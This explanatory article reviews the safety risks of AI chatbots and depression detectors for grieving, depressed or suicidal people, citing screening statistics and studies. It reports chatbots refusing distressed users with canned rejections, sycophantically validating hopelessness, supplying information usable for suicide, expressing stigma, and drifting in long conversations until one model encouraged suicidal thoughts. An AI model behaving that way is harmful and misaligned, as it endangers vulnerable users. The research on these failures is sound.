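# Safety risks of AI in grief support and depression detection

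## What are these systems, and what conditions do they deal with?

Two kinds of AI systems are now used with people who are grieving, depressed or suicidal. Chatbots exchange messages with a person. Classification systems use a sample of someone's speech, writing or medical records to estimate whether that person is depressed. Both raise safety questions because these people may be in danger and a mistake can happen without another human noticing.

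In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, one in ten said they use chatbots for emotional support (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Among adults under 30, the share was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Pew asked whether people ever do this, so the figures include both people who complained to a chatbot once and people who confide in one every night.

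### Systems that talk and systems that classify

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini will attempt almost any task, and emotional support is one of hundreds of uses. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, treat them as the default AI therapist for many people in crisis because they are the chatbots most people have. Companion apps, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer an ongoing personal relationship with an artificial character. Therapy apps such as Wysa have mental health as their stated purpose. Griefbots imitate a particular person who has died, usually by drawing on messages or recordings the person left behind. *Non-death loss and GenAI* places them in an emerging field of "grief tech".

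These categories overlap in practice, because a user can ask a general chatbot to play a therapist or the user's dead father, and it may well comply. A product's label is therefore a poor guide to how people use it.

To build a classification system, developers collect recordings, posts or records from people already labeled as depressed or not, based on a questionnaire or interview. They then train a model to find patterns associated with that label, such as word choice or the length of pauses. The model gives each new person a score, and the system flags the person if the score crosses a threshold. Because the model learns to predict the original label, its accuracy measures agreement with that label, even when the label is wrong.

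Many products combine the two kinds of system by running a chatbot alongside a safety classifier, a separate model that scores messages for risk and can trigger a warning, a block or a referral. The market includes both medical and non-medical products. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing by the US regulator of medical devices, describes tens of thousands of mental health apps, some with features that analyse speech, text or facial expressions. Most are consumer wellness products that the agency has never reviewed, and users may not know the difference.

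### Grief, depression and thoughts of suicide

Grief is the natural response to losing someone close. Psychiatric Times' *How can clinicians distinguish between ordinary grief, depression, and prolonged grief disorder?* describes the hallmark of acute grief as an intense focus on thoughts and memories of the dead person, together with sadness and yearning. Grief follows no fixed sequence. The five stages often associated with it, from denial to acceptance, come from a 1969 book by Elisabeth Kübler-Ross about people who were themselves dying. For most bereaved people, the pain eases over time without treatment.

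Prolonged grief disorder is a diagnosis for grief that stays intense and disabling long after a death. The American Psychiatric Association's *Prolonged Grief Disorder* sets out the criteria. For an adult, the death must have happened at least a year ago. The person must long intensely for the one who died or be unable to stop thinking about them, and must have had at least three of eight other symptoms nearly every day for the past month. These symptoms include disbelief about the death, emotional numbness, intense loneliness and a sense that part of oneself has died. The grief must also last longer than is expected in the person's society, culture or religion.

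The association added this diagnosis to its manual, the DSM-5-TR, only in March 2022. The World Health Organization's manual, the ICD-11, sets the minimum at six months after the death instead of twelve, so a widow could qualify for the diagnosis under the ICD-11 at eight months but not under the DSM-5-TR. Estimates of how common the disorder is also vary. The American Psychiatric Association estimates that it affects 4% to 15% of bereaved adults, while *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* cites research that found it in about 10% of people after a natural death and 49% after an unnatural or traumatic one, such as an accident, a suicide or a killing.

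Major depression can occur without a loss. A diagnosis requires at least five of nine symptoms over the same two weeks, including either low mood or a loss of interest and pleasure. Other symptoms include exhaustion, guilt, poor concentration and disturbed sleep or appetite. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025) cites a World Health Organization estimate that about 5% of adults worldwide have major depression.

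A recently bereaved person can easily show five of those nine symptoms, so older editions of the American manual told clinicians not to diagnose major depression, in most cases, within two months of a death. The 2013 edition dropped this exception, leaving clinicians to distinguish grief from depression by the character of the symptoms. Psychiatric Times' *What Constitutes “Too Sad”?* (2026) summarises the current guidance. In grief, the pain comes and goes with reminders of the dead person, moments of pleasure remain possible, and self-esteem is mostly preserved. In depression, the low mood persists whatever the person is thinking about, with pervasive self-criticism and feelings of worthlessness. Thoughts of death also tend to differ. A grieving person may want to join the one who died, while a depressed person may feel undeserving of life. A person can have both conditions.

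When a grieving person speaks of wanting to be with someone who has died, the words alone don't show whether they are suicidal. The article describes Joshua, a 78-year-old whose wife June had died three months earlier. He had lost 25 pounds, scored high on a depression questionnaire and spoke of wanting to be "with June". His psychiatrist was worried at first. She asked whether he intended to end his life, had a plan or had the means, and he said no to each. She diagnosed an adjustment disorder (a reaction to a stressful event that goes beyond what is expected), suggested an antidepressant and a grief group, and saw him often. Six months later he was spending weekends at his grandchildren's games.

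Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead and active when the thoughts include intent or a plan. Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die. It often occurs in people who also have suicidal thoughts, and past self-injury is a warning sign for later suicide. Suicidal ideation is not a diagnosis. It can accompany depression or prolonged grief, but people with neither can also develop it because of other illness, isolation or a legal or personal disaster.

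Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people do not move steadily along this range. They can approach a crisis and draw back within a single conversation, so a judgement that was right at the first message may be wrong by the tenth. Clinicians weigh what a person says against their circumstances and history. The most reliable indicators clinicians have are earlier suicide attempts and self-injury, but most AI systems have no access to that history.

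### What a questionnaire measures, and what an interview adds

The PHQ-9 is a nine-item questionnaire for depressive symptoms. People rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", for a total between 0 and 27. The usual cutoff is a total of 10 or more. The ninth item covers thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. The PHQ-8 is the same questionnaire without that item.

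Researchers have two reasons for preferring the PHQ-8 to the PHQ-9. First, Gómez-Gómez, Benítez and colleagues (2023), in *Utility of PHQ-2, PHQ-8 and PHQ-9 for detecting major depression*, point to evidence that the ninth item measures suicide risk inaccurately, especially outside psychiatric care. Second, *Attention Allocation for Dysphoric Information in Adults with Depression Symptoms* explains that in an online study, nobody may be available to follow up if a participant reports suicidal thoughts. Both reasons are sensible, but a detector trained on PHQ-8 scores gets no direct information about suicidal thoughts from those labels.

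A diagnostic interview covers much the same symptoms, but also what else might explain them. In a semi-structured interview, the reference standard in research, a trained clinician probes the answers, applies judgement and rules out other causes. A fully structured interview is a script that a lay interviewer can read aloud, which makes it cheaper and more uniform but leaves no room for judgement. In the depression section of the CIDI, a widely used script, the interviewer starts with two screening questions and asks 31 more only if the person says yes to at least one of them. Different types of interview can produce very different results. In one comparison that Gómez-Gómez and colleagues cite, the CIDI identified only 53% of the people who had depression according to a clinician-led interview. The strength of a diagnosis "confirmed by interview" therefore depends on which interview was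 used.

A high questionnaire score is a reason to look further. A man widowed last month who feels low, sleeps badly, eats little and takes no interest in anything nearly every day would score 12 points on those four items alone. The questionnaire cannot record that his wife has just died. In *The PHQ-9*, the paper that introduced the scale's severity scoring, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) expected a clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania before making any diagnosis.

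In their study, mental health professionals who had not seen the questionnaires interviewed 580 primary care patients, 103 of whom had scored 10 or more. Of those 103, 36 had major depression, 34 had a lesser depressive disorder, and 33 had no depressive disorder. Köse and colleagues warn that surveys that count high scorers as depressed can overstate the true rate two- to threefold.

### How to count the errors

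Suppose a test screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 are depressed. All the counts here are invented.

| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags the person | 85 | 135 | 220 |
| Test clears the person | 15 | 765 | 780 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly flags, here 85 out of 100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears, here 765 out of 900, also 85%. The 15 depressed people whom the test cleared are false negatives. The term also covers conversations in which a system misses a risk. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 85 out of 220, or only 39%.

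Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is. If 1,000 people take the same test and 20 of them are depressed, it will flag 17 of those 20, along with 147 people who are not depressed. The positive predictive value falls to about 10%, even though sensitivity and specificity are both still 85%. Those accuracy figures are realistic, since Köse and colleagues report the same pooled values for the PHQ-9 at a cutoff of 10.

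Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In a study by Kroenke and colleagues, raising the PHQ-9 cutoff from 10 to 15 increased specificity from 88% to 95% but lowered sensitivity from 88% to 68%, so nearly a third of the patients with major depression would have gone unflagged.

Suicide is even harder to predict. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. No person or AI system can identify those few with any confidence. But a chatbot can be useful without predicting deaths if it notices that someone may need help. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on the response, since giving someone an unneeded helpline number does little harm, but sending police to their door can do real harm.

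### Four things a safe system has to do

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in simulated mental health conversations. Its description of safe support amounts to four tasks: a system must recognise the distress, judge how urgent it is, reply without adding harm, and bring in human help when the person needs it. Judging urgency includes asking about the person's situation, because people often disclose risk indirectly and the first message seldom contains enough information.

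A system that does one task well won't necessarily do another well. Suppose a man whose wife died ten weeks ago asks a general chatbot for a letter to cancel her phone contract. He adds, "I only kept it for her voicemail. I won't need it now, I'll be with her soon." The chatbot could write a good letter and still miss the sign that he may be thinking of suicide.

The chatbot might write a tidy cancellation letter and wish him a good evening. It has then failed to recognise any distress. Or it might offer condolences, take his last words for the ordinary longing of a widower, and never ask what he means by "soon". It has seen the grief and misjudged the urgency. He may be expressing a religious hope of reunion or he may mean tonight, and only a question would tell. (An immediate instruction to call an ambulance would misjudge a merely religious remark in the other direction.)

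Suppose the chatbot does ask, and he answers that he intends to end his life. It gives him the number of a crisis line, but in the same message it tells him that wanting to join her proves how deep their love was. The chatbot has recognized the risk, treated it as urgent and referred him to help, but it has still made the danger worse. Alternatively, it talks with him patiently and tactfully for an hour but never mentions a crisis line, a doctor or the daughter he spoke of earlier, so nobody who could reach him knows that he is in danger.

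Trained people also find some of these tasks harder than others. When clinicians rated the same simulated conversations for Vowels and colleagues, pairs of them agreed 82% of the time on items about identifying suicide risk, but only 66% of the time on its severity.

A depression detector does far less than this. It is designed only to recognise a condition and perhaps grade its severity. Whoever receives the score has to respond to the patient and provide human help. If nobody reads the score, the patient is no better off than before the test.

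## Why do chatbots give insensitive or harmful replies to people in distress?

Language models are trained in two stages, and either can leave a model with habits that do little harm in most conversations but considerable harm when the user is in despair. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of human writing, and it picks up the prejudices in that writing along with the knowledge. Its developer then trains it on examples of good replies and rewards it for replies that score well. A long conversation can also weaken habits that the developer meant to be permanent.

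Researchers have better evidence for some causes of bad replies than for others. In experiments that changed one thing about a model or a conversation and measured the effect, they have tested training in a warmer tone, pushback from users and, on a small scale, a model's drift from its usual character. Other explanations are inferences from what the models wrote, including the ideas that stigma comes from training text and that stock sympathy leaves people feeling dismissed.

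### Answering the request and missing the risk

Developers train chatbots to do what the user asks, and usually only the request matters. But a person in distress may hint at danger in one sentence and make a request in the next, like the widower who wanted to cancel his wife's phone contract. The chatbot can then answer the explicit request and miss the danger, which it has to infer.

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb et al., 2025) tested how models handle such messages. A psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms, including suicidal thoughts, delusions and mania. One mentioned a lost job and then asked a factual question whose answer could help someone find a means of suicide. An appropriate reply would withhold the answer. GPT-4o, which ChatGPT ran on at the time, expressed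 sympathy about the job and supplied the facts. When the researchers placed part of a real therapy transcript before the message, GPT-4o advised the user to contact a mental health professional but still supplied the facts.

The second reply is stranger because it responded to the distress, but this had no effect on how it answered the question. The largest model in the test, from Meta's Llama family, also gave the facts when smaller Llama models did not, so greater ability did not prevent this failure, at least on this message.

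Most of the models replied appropriately to the suicidal messages about 80% of the time, while sixteen human therapists replied appropriately to 93% of the whole set of ten messages. The models' figure is based on only two messages, so the experiment is better evidence of how the failure happens than of how often. It was also measured with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) in which Moore and colleagues summarised the standards for therapists in ten clinical guidelines and manuals. The prompt greatly improved the replies.

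Newer models have since replaced all the ones in that study, but the difficulty persists. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that seem ordinary on their own but mean something different when they follow signs of distress. The company trained its models to connect such requests with the earlier signs. It also had a separate model write short factual notes, called safety summaries, so that ChatGPT could take account of warning signs from earlier conversations. In OpenAI's internal tests, safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. Across separate conversations, the improvement was 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model in May 2026.

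OpenAI published no baseline rates and built the tests from difficult cases, so readers cannot tell from these figures how often ChatGPT still fails. The figures do support the view that chatbots give harmful replies partly because they fail to interpret a request in light of what came before, since replies become safer once a model learns to do so.

Some signs of suicide risk are hard to catch because the person never mentions death. Saltz and Leibowicz give two that psychologists link to a desire for suicide: believing that one is a burden on others and feeling cut off from them. Either can come up in a conversation that seems to be about work or money.

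### Training on approval

In the second stage of training, a model writes replies, the developer scores them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score depends on several things, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether people like it. People tend to like agreement. A man who writes that nothing will ever improve may prefer to hear that he has every reason to feel that way, and if his preference counts towards the score, training makes the model more likely to agree with him. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

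In one case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days. The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" replies to too much weight on short-term feedback. Its longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledged that the model had gone past flattery into "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

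The ChatGPT update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse.

User approval also helped the update pass testing. The small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI released it on that basis, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

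This is a developer's diagnosis after the fact, and it concerns several changes made at once. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested a closely related cause, training for warmth, in a controlled experiment. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then compared each model with its original on factual questions, including medical exam questions and questions about conspiracy theories. The originals were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average.

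The researchers then added other details to the questions, such as the user's feelings or a mistaken belief. Sadness widened the gap more than any other emotion or circumstance they tried.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question, with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question, with sadness | 11.9 |
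| The question, with a mistaken belief | 11 |
| The question, with a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

To check whether any retraining would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a curt, neutral style. Those models did about as well as the originals, and in some cases better. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. Instructing a model to be warm through its system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. The warm models still refused harmful requests at the usual rate, so a developer who tested only for refusals would have missed the problem.

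A change of tone was enough to make these models sycophantic, even though nobody rewarded them for winning approval. This may be because people often soften the truth when they are being kind, and models learn from what people write. Removing user ratings from training would therefore not necessarily eliminate sycophancy, especially in a companion app with an affectionate character.

The experiment is less informative about despair because there is no correct answer against which to score a reply to a user who believes life is hopeless, as there is for a factual question. Ibrahim and colleagues found early signs that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. The evidence on hopelessness itself comes from transcripts.

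Much of it is in the work of Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. Over 18 months they followed seven peer counsellors with training in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to examine and revise unhelpful thoughts. The counsellors wrote prompts telling chatbots to act as CBT counsellors, tried them on themselves in 110 sessions and met every week to discuss what had happened. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model answered the words of real clients from published sessions with human counsellors. From all this the researchers drew up a list of 15 risks in five groups:

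- Lack of contextual adaptation: applying one method to everybody and ignoring the client's circumstances.
- Poor therapeutic collaboration: lecturing the client, validating unhealthy beliefs, or wrongly blaming clients for their own distress.
- Deceptive empathy: claiming to understand, or posing as a companion.
- Unfair discrimination: bias over gender, culture or religion.
- Lack of safety and crisis management: mishandling a crisis, failing to refer the client to anyone, or ending the conversation.

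In one simulated session, a client felt that her father wished she had never been born and that she was a burden. The model replied that this was a heavy burden for her to bear. The psychologists thought the reply reinforced her belief, whereas a CBT therapist would have helped her question it. The reply also did not address a possible warning sign, since feeling like a burden is one of the signs that Saltz and Leibowicz describe.

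One defence of the model is that repeating a client's feeling back to them is an ordinary counselling technique. Whether it comforts the client or confirms the feeling depends partly on what the counsellor asks next. There was no real follow-up in these sessions, because the client's next words were a response to someone else.

Moore and colleagues recorded chatbots agreeing with users in ways that are harder to defend. When one message came from a user who believed they were dead, none of the language models told the user otherwise. Noni, a chatbot on the therapy platform 7 Cups, sympathised with the difficult feelings that can come "after passing away".

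### Stigma and stereotypes learned from text

Moore and colleagues measured stigma using a method from surveys of the American public. They gave models short descriptions of fictional people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or everyday troubles, and asked whether the model would work closely with the person, live next door to them or have them marry into the family. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. No model stigmatised the people with everyday troubles. Four of the five models stigmatised depression less than schizophrenia and alcohol dependence.

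These answers probably come from the training text. People often write about mental illness in connection with violence and unreliability, and a model that learns to predict such writing will learn the association. This is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because the experiment measured the answers and not where they came from.

It is less clear what the answers mean for a depressed user. Survey questions about neighbours don't literally apply to a model, and Moore and colleagues accept that survey answers may not match behaviour in a conversation. They base their concern on an analogy with human clinicians, whose stigma leads to poorer care and misdiagnosis. Multiple-choice answers may also miss some stigma, since a model can reach an acceptable answer through prejudiced reasoning. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) therefore followed up the work by having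 Claude, Llama and DeepSeek models write out their reasoning, and classified the stigma in it using a scheme that drew on clinical expertise.

Iftikhar and colleagues found stereotyping in chatbot conversations. One user from the Global South was distressed because looking after themselves conflicted with their family's values. The model advised independence and personal boundaries, roughly the opposite of the values they were struggling with. A peer counsellor noticed that messages about a female perpetrator often triggered a content warning, while the session continued normally when the perpetrator was male. A description of a ritual from a minority faith also triggered a warning.

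A separate moderation filter, rather than the model's own training, could have produced those warnings. They are also one group's observations from particular sessions. To establish a bias, someone would have to send the same message many times, changing only the one detail.

### Stock empathy and canned refusals

A reply can seem insensitive even if nothing in it is false or dangerous. The practitioners who worked with Iftikhar and colleagues complained of stock phrases such as "I hear you" and "I can imagine", which the models produced whenever a client disclosed a feeling. One client, an only child, had looked after their mother. After she died, the client kept busy at work to avoid feeling anything and did not know what to do. The model replied "Oh, dear friend. I see you" and declared its wholehearted empathy. Neither sentence mentions the mother, the years of care or the avoidance.

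Training may encourage chatbots to rely on generic sympathetic phrases. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to shift to supportive, empathic language when someone writes of wanting to hurt themselves, according to *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). A phrase that suits almost any sad message will score tolerably on all of them, which could be why models fall back on it. These studies did not test that explanation.

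The practitioners objected to the chatbots' pretence of understanding as much as to their clumsiness. They argued that a program that claims to understand someone is claiming an experience it does not have, and that a lonely user may come to depend on it. One peer counsellor granted that good therapists use very similar phrases to good effect, but felt the phrases were wrong coming from a machine. Many users seem not to mind, though. Moore and colleagues cite a survey of US adults with mental health conditions who used language models. Of those who had turned to one for support, more than half found it helpful, while 9% had received dismissive, incorrect or offensive statements.

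Fewer people defend canned refusals. In one of the simulated sessions, a client wrote at half past three in the morning that they felt lonely and found it all too depressing. The chatbot replied that it was sorry but was "unable to provide the help that you need". It recommended a professional or a trusted person but gave no crisis line. One of the psychologists pointed out that the client had been talking about rejection and the chatbot had responded with another rejection.

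Refusals probably began as a precaution. A developer who wants a model never to assist with self-harm can train it to decline anything close to the subject, which may include ordinary sadness. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off a person in crisis may itself be harmful because it wastes a chance to help. OpenAI has since adopted a method called safe completions, which trains a model to give as much help as it safely can, even if the answer is only partial.

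The evidence for both habits is the judgement of practitioners who read transcripts. Iftikhar and colleagues did not measure how clients felt on receiving such replies, and they tested models from the GPT-3 to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 generations, which developers have since replaced. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that replies falling short of its own standards dropped by 65% to 80% after it worked with more than 170 mental health experts.

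Similar faults persist in newer models. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, in conversations of up to ten turns. The researchers got every model to invalidate simulated clients, blame them for their distress or encourage dependence. Their software kept revising the client's messages until the model failed or the attempts ran out, so the results show worst cases, which ordinary users would encounter much less often.

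### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later gives an answer that breaks its rules.

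A model composes each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, so each concession it makes to the user influences the replies that follow. After a hundred messages, the model is continuing a long record of one relationship, and that record competes with the developer's training in shaping its replies.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures how close a model is to its usual character at each turn of a conversation. It uses the model's activations, the long list of numbers that makes up its internal state while it runs. The researchers averaged the activations of models behaving as ordinary assistants, did the same for models playing other characters, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction called the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it shows how close it is to its usual character.

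The researchers then tracked Llama 3.3 70B turn by turn as it talked with a simulated user in distress. The model was cautious at first, but as the user grew attached, its position moved steadily away from the assistant end. It claimed a special relationship with the user and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers repeated the conversation and limited this drift by correcting activations that left a safe range, the model stayed friendly and gently suggested that the user also seek out other people.

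The researchers intervened on the drift itself, so their study provides causal evidence, which transcripts alone cannot. However, it is a single case study of one model, and they do not claim that the corrected replies were the best possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists therapy-like conversations with emotionally vulnerable users among those that naturally push a model off its usual character, which would mean that the safeguards are weakest for the users who most need them.

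In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied when a chatbot's support goes wrong. They wrote profiles for 50 simulated patients and tested each one with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 turns, stopping as soon as the model crossed a boundary. The models usually did so by turning comfort into a guarantee, such as telling a frightened person that they will definitely be fine, which the person may take as a medical opinion. The first breach came after 9.2 turns on average when the simulated patients followed a fixed script, and after 4.6 when they adapted their messages to press on any sign that the model was softening.

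These figures don't isolate the effect of conversation length, because the scripts began with everyday worries and grew steadily more demanding. Adaptive patients halved the time, which suggests that pressure matters at least as much as the number of messages.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots, varying the teenager's responses within the same scenario. When the teenager pushed back against an answer, failures to keep to proper limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. This affected more than 80% of the chatbots, though these figures are for chatbots without special instructions about teenage users. The study dates from November 2026, so the tendency to give way under pressure outlasted GPT-4o. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested much longer conversations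 and found that safety kept declining under persistent pressure, and that a safe first reply did not reliably predict safe later ones.

Performance may not inevitably decline as conversations get longer. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a safety system built for mental health conversations and found no significant difference in performance between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18. The comparison stops at 18 turns, but some people talk to the same chatbot for months.

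### Human therapists also make mistakes

Therapists can be dismissive or prejudiced too, and they sometimes agree with a client when they should not. The therapists Moore and colleagues tested gave inappropriate replies 7% of the time. In the study by Iftikhar and colleagues, psychologists reviewed only chatbots' replies, so the study cannot show that chatbots commit any of the 15 faults more often than a person would.

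In Brown University's announcement of the research, *New study* (2025), Iftikhar agreed that human therapists are open to the same risks, but she saw accountability as the difference. A therapist answers to a governing board and can be liable for malpractice, and she saw no established equivalent for a chatbot acting as a counsellor. Accountability can't undo a bad reply, but it lets someone investigate it and stop the therapist from practising. A chatbot can also endanger far more people than a careless therapist, whose mistakes affect only their own clients. The GPT-4o update went out to a product with hundreds of millions of users.

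Many people who want chatbots to act as therapists point to the shortage of care. Moore and colleagues cite a figure that only 48% of Americans who need mental health care receive it. For the rest, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a friend, a search engine or nobody, and neither study compared chatbots with any of those.

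## What goes wrong when bereaved people turn to AI?

Some bereaved people turn to a chatbot because they feel their friends are tired of hearing about their grief. *Remember You* (2026), a study of griefbot users, quotes one who told a friend about a grandfather's death, and the friend replied that what's done is done. For *The "Conversation" about Loss* (2023), Xygkou, Siriaraya and colleagues interviewed ten mourners who were already using chatbots. One woman who had lost her father had plenty of support but worried about repeating herself to family and friends. A chatbot is available late at night, no matter how often the user has said the same things.

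One woman was using a griefbot of her father. Other mourners talk about the dead person to a general chatbot, a companion app or a therapy app, which then acts as a kind of grief counsellor. Both kinds of chatbot can misread what a mourner means. A griefbot also attributes new statements to the dead person, who can no longer object to them.

### One sentence with two meanings

Suppose a woman whose husband died five weeks ago has been asking a general chatbot for help with thank-you letters. Late in the evening she types, "I just want to be with him again."

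She could use the same words whether she only misses him or is thinking of suicide. Xygkou and colleagues note that prolonged grief disorder carries a risk of suicide. The disorder can't be diagnosed five weeks after a death, so the lack of a diagnosis is no evidence that she is safe.

If a widow's message means only that she misses her husband, a stock reply with a hotline number will probably hurt her. Several of the mourners in the interviews had chosen a chatbot partly to get away from that kind of reaction. One man said that after his fiancée died, nearly everyone made him feel "like I was a three legged dog", and that he could speak freely to a simulation because it was incapable of judging him. A widow who gets such a reply may stop mentioning her husband, and the chatbot will then have less information if her longing later becomes more dangerous.

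When a widow tells an AI that she wants to be with her husband, sympathy alone fails her if she is thinking of suicide. A reply that of course she wants to be with him, and that a love like theirs doesn't end, might comfort her if she only misses him, but it could sound like agreement if she is considering suicide.

The chatbot can't tell which woman it is talking to, but it can ask. It might say that she must miss him terribly, and then ask whether she means that she longs for him or that she is thinking of ending her life. If she answers that she just misses him, the conversation can go back to him, and the question will have caused her only a moment's discomfort. If she says she sometimes hopes not to wake up, she has described passive suicidal ideation, and the chatbot needs to ask about intent and plans and encourage her to involve someone she trusts or a clinician. If she says she intends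 to die tonight, she needs immediate help from a person, and the chatbot's reply should include the hotline number, even though it would have insulted the other woman.

Asking has limits, partly because a widow may say no when the truth is yes. The psychiatrist who treated Joshua, the widower who wanted to be "with June", asked him much the same things, but she also knew his history and kept seeing him for months. And if a chatbot had asked every time a widow mentioned her husband, the question would have become another stock response.

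### Advice that a mourner may not need

Chatbots can also be too quick to offer solutions to a grieving person. Xygkou and colleagues write that a mourner doesn't necessarily need answers or advice, and may be helped most by someone simply being there. Language models seem to be bad at providing this kind of support.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 49 models in seven areas, including grief. In each three-turn conversation, another model played the person in need of support, and an LLM judge (a language model that grades replies against a written rubric) scored the results from 1 to 10. The leading models were weakest at knowing when not to give advice. The score for this skill fell by 2.44 points from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, while the average across all nine measures fell by only 0.32, so a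 developer watching only the average would have seen almost no change. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to listen and not try to solve the problem, its score rose by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level, which shows that GPT-5 could hold back advice but didn't do so by default.

These scores combine all seven areas, so they don't show that models handle grief worse than, say, loneliness. They also depend on the judges, whose scores only loosely matched human ratings of real support conversations (a rank correlation of about 0.4 at best, where 1 is perfect agreement). Huang and colleagues argue that human ratings are a shaky standard because people agree so poorly about such conversations. That is a fair point, but it doesn't establish whether a mourner would prefer the replies that the judges preferred.

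A related worry is that a chatbot will treat ordinary grief as an illness. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models for treatment recommendations in 19 cases and collected 35,055 replies. One case, included as a control, was a person in uncomplicated grief three weeks after losing a spouse. Each case came in three versions, one each from a clinician, a relative and the person concerned. The researchers asked one open question about what the model would recommend and four yes-or-no questions about medication, therapy, medical procedures and apps. Three weeks into a bereavement, "no" would often be a sensible answer to those four questions.

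Across all the cases, asking models about a particular type of treatment led them to suggest more options that they rated negatively when scoring a full list, though they usually attached conditions. A widow who asks whether there are "any meds" she should take may therefore, because of her wording, get a suggestion that the model would otherwise rate as poor. But Flathers and colleagues report this pattern for the whole collection of cases and deliberately set no correct answers, so the finding is a reason for concern about grief support but doesn't measure how often it goes wrong.

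Mourners who used companion apps described more ordinary annoyances. One man said his Replika could lose track of the subject within two sentences. Another said his began to act as if it were angry with him, for no reason he could find, when he was trying to talk about his stepfather's death. Most of the ten mourners preferred a human therapist for actual therapy and saw the chatbot as an addition to it.

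One widower in the interviews, who had made Replika his virtual girlfriend, said that he had been close to suicide and believed the app had saved his life. He later went back to restaurants and made new friends. Nobody can know what would have happened to him without the app, and his interviewers thought his claim looked exaggerated, but a reported benefit like this should be considered alongside the feared harms. The sample gives little basis for generalising from his case, though. Xygkou and colleagues recruited people from social media and chatbot forums who were already using the technology. Nine of the ten were men, and none had failed to form a connection with a chatbot. People who had tried one, hated it and deleted it were unlikely to be included.

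### How to build a griefbot from someone's messages

To imitate a particular man, a developer collects his chat messages, emails, letters, social media posts and perhaps transcripts of recordings. Chat messages are especially useful because they pair what someone wrote to him with his reply. The developer can train a language model further on those pairs, so that it becomes more likely to reply as he did. A cheaper method is to give an unmodified model a prompt that describes him, includes some of his messages and instructs it to answer as he would.

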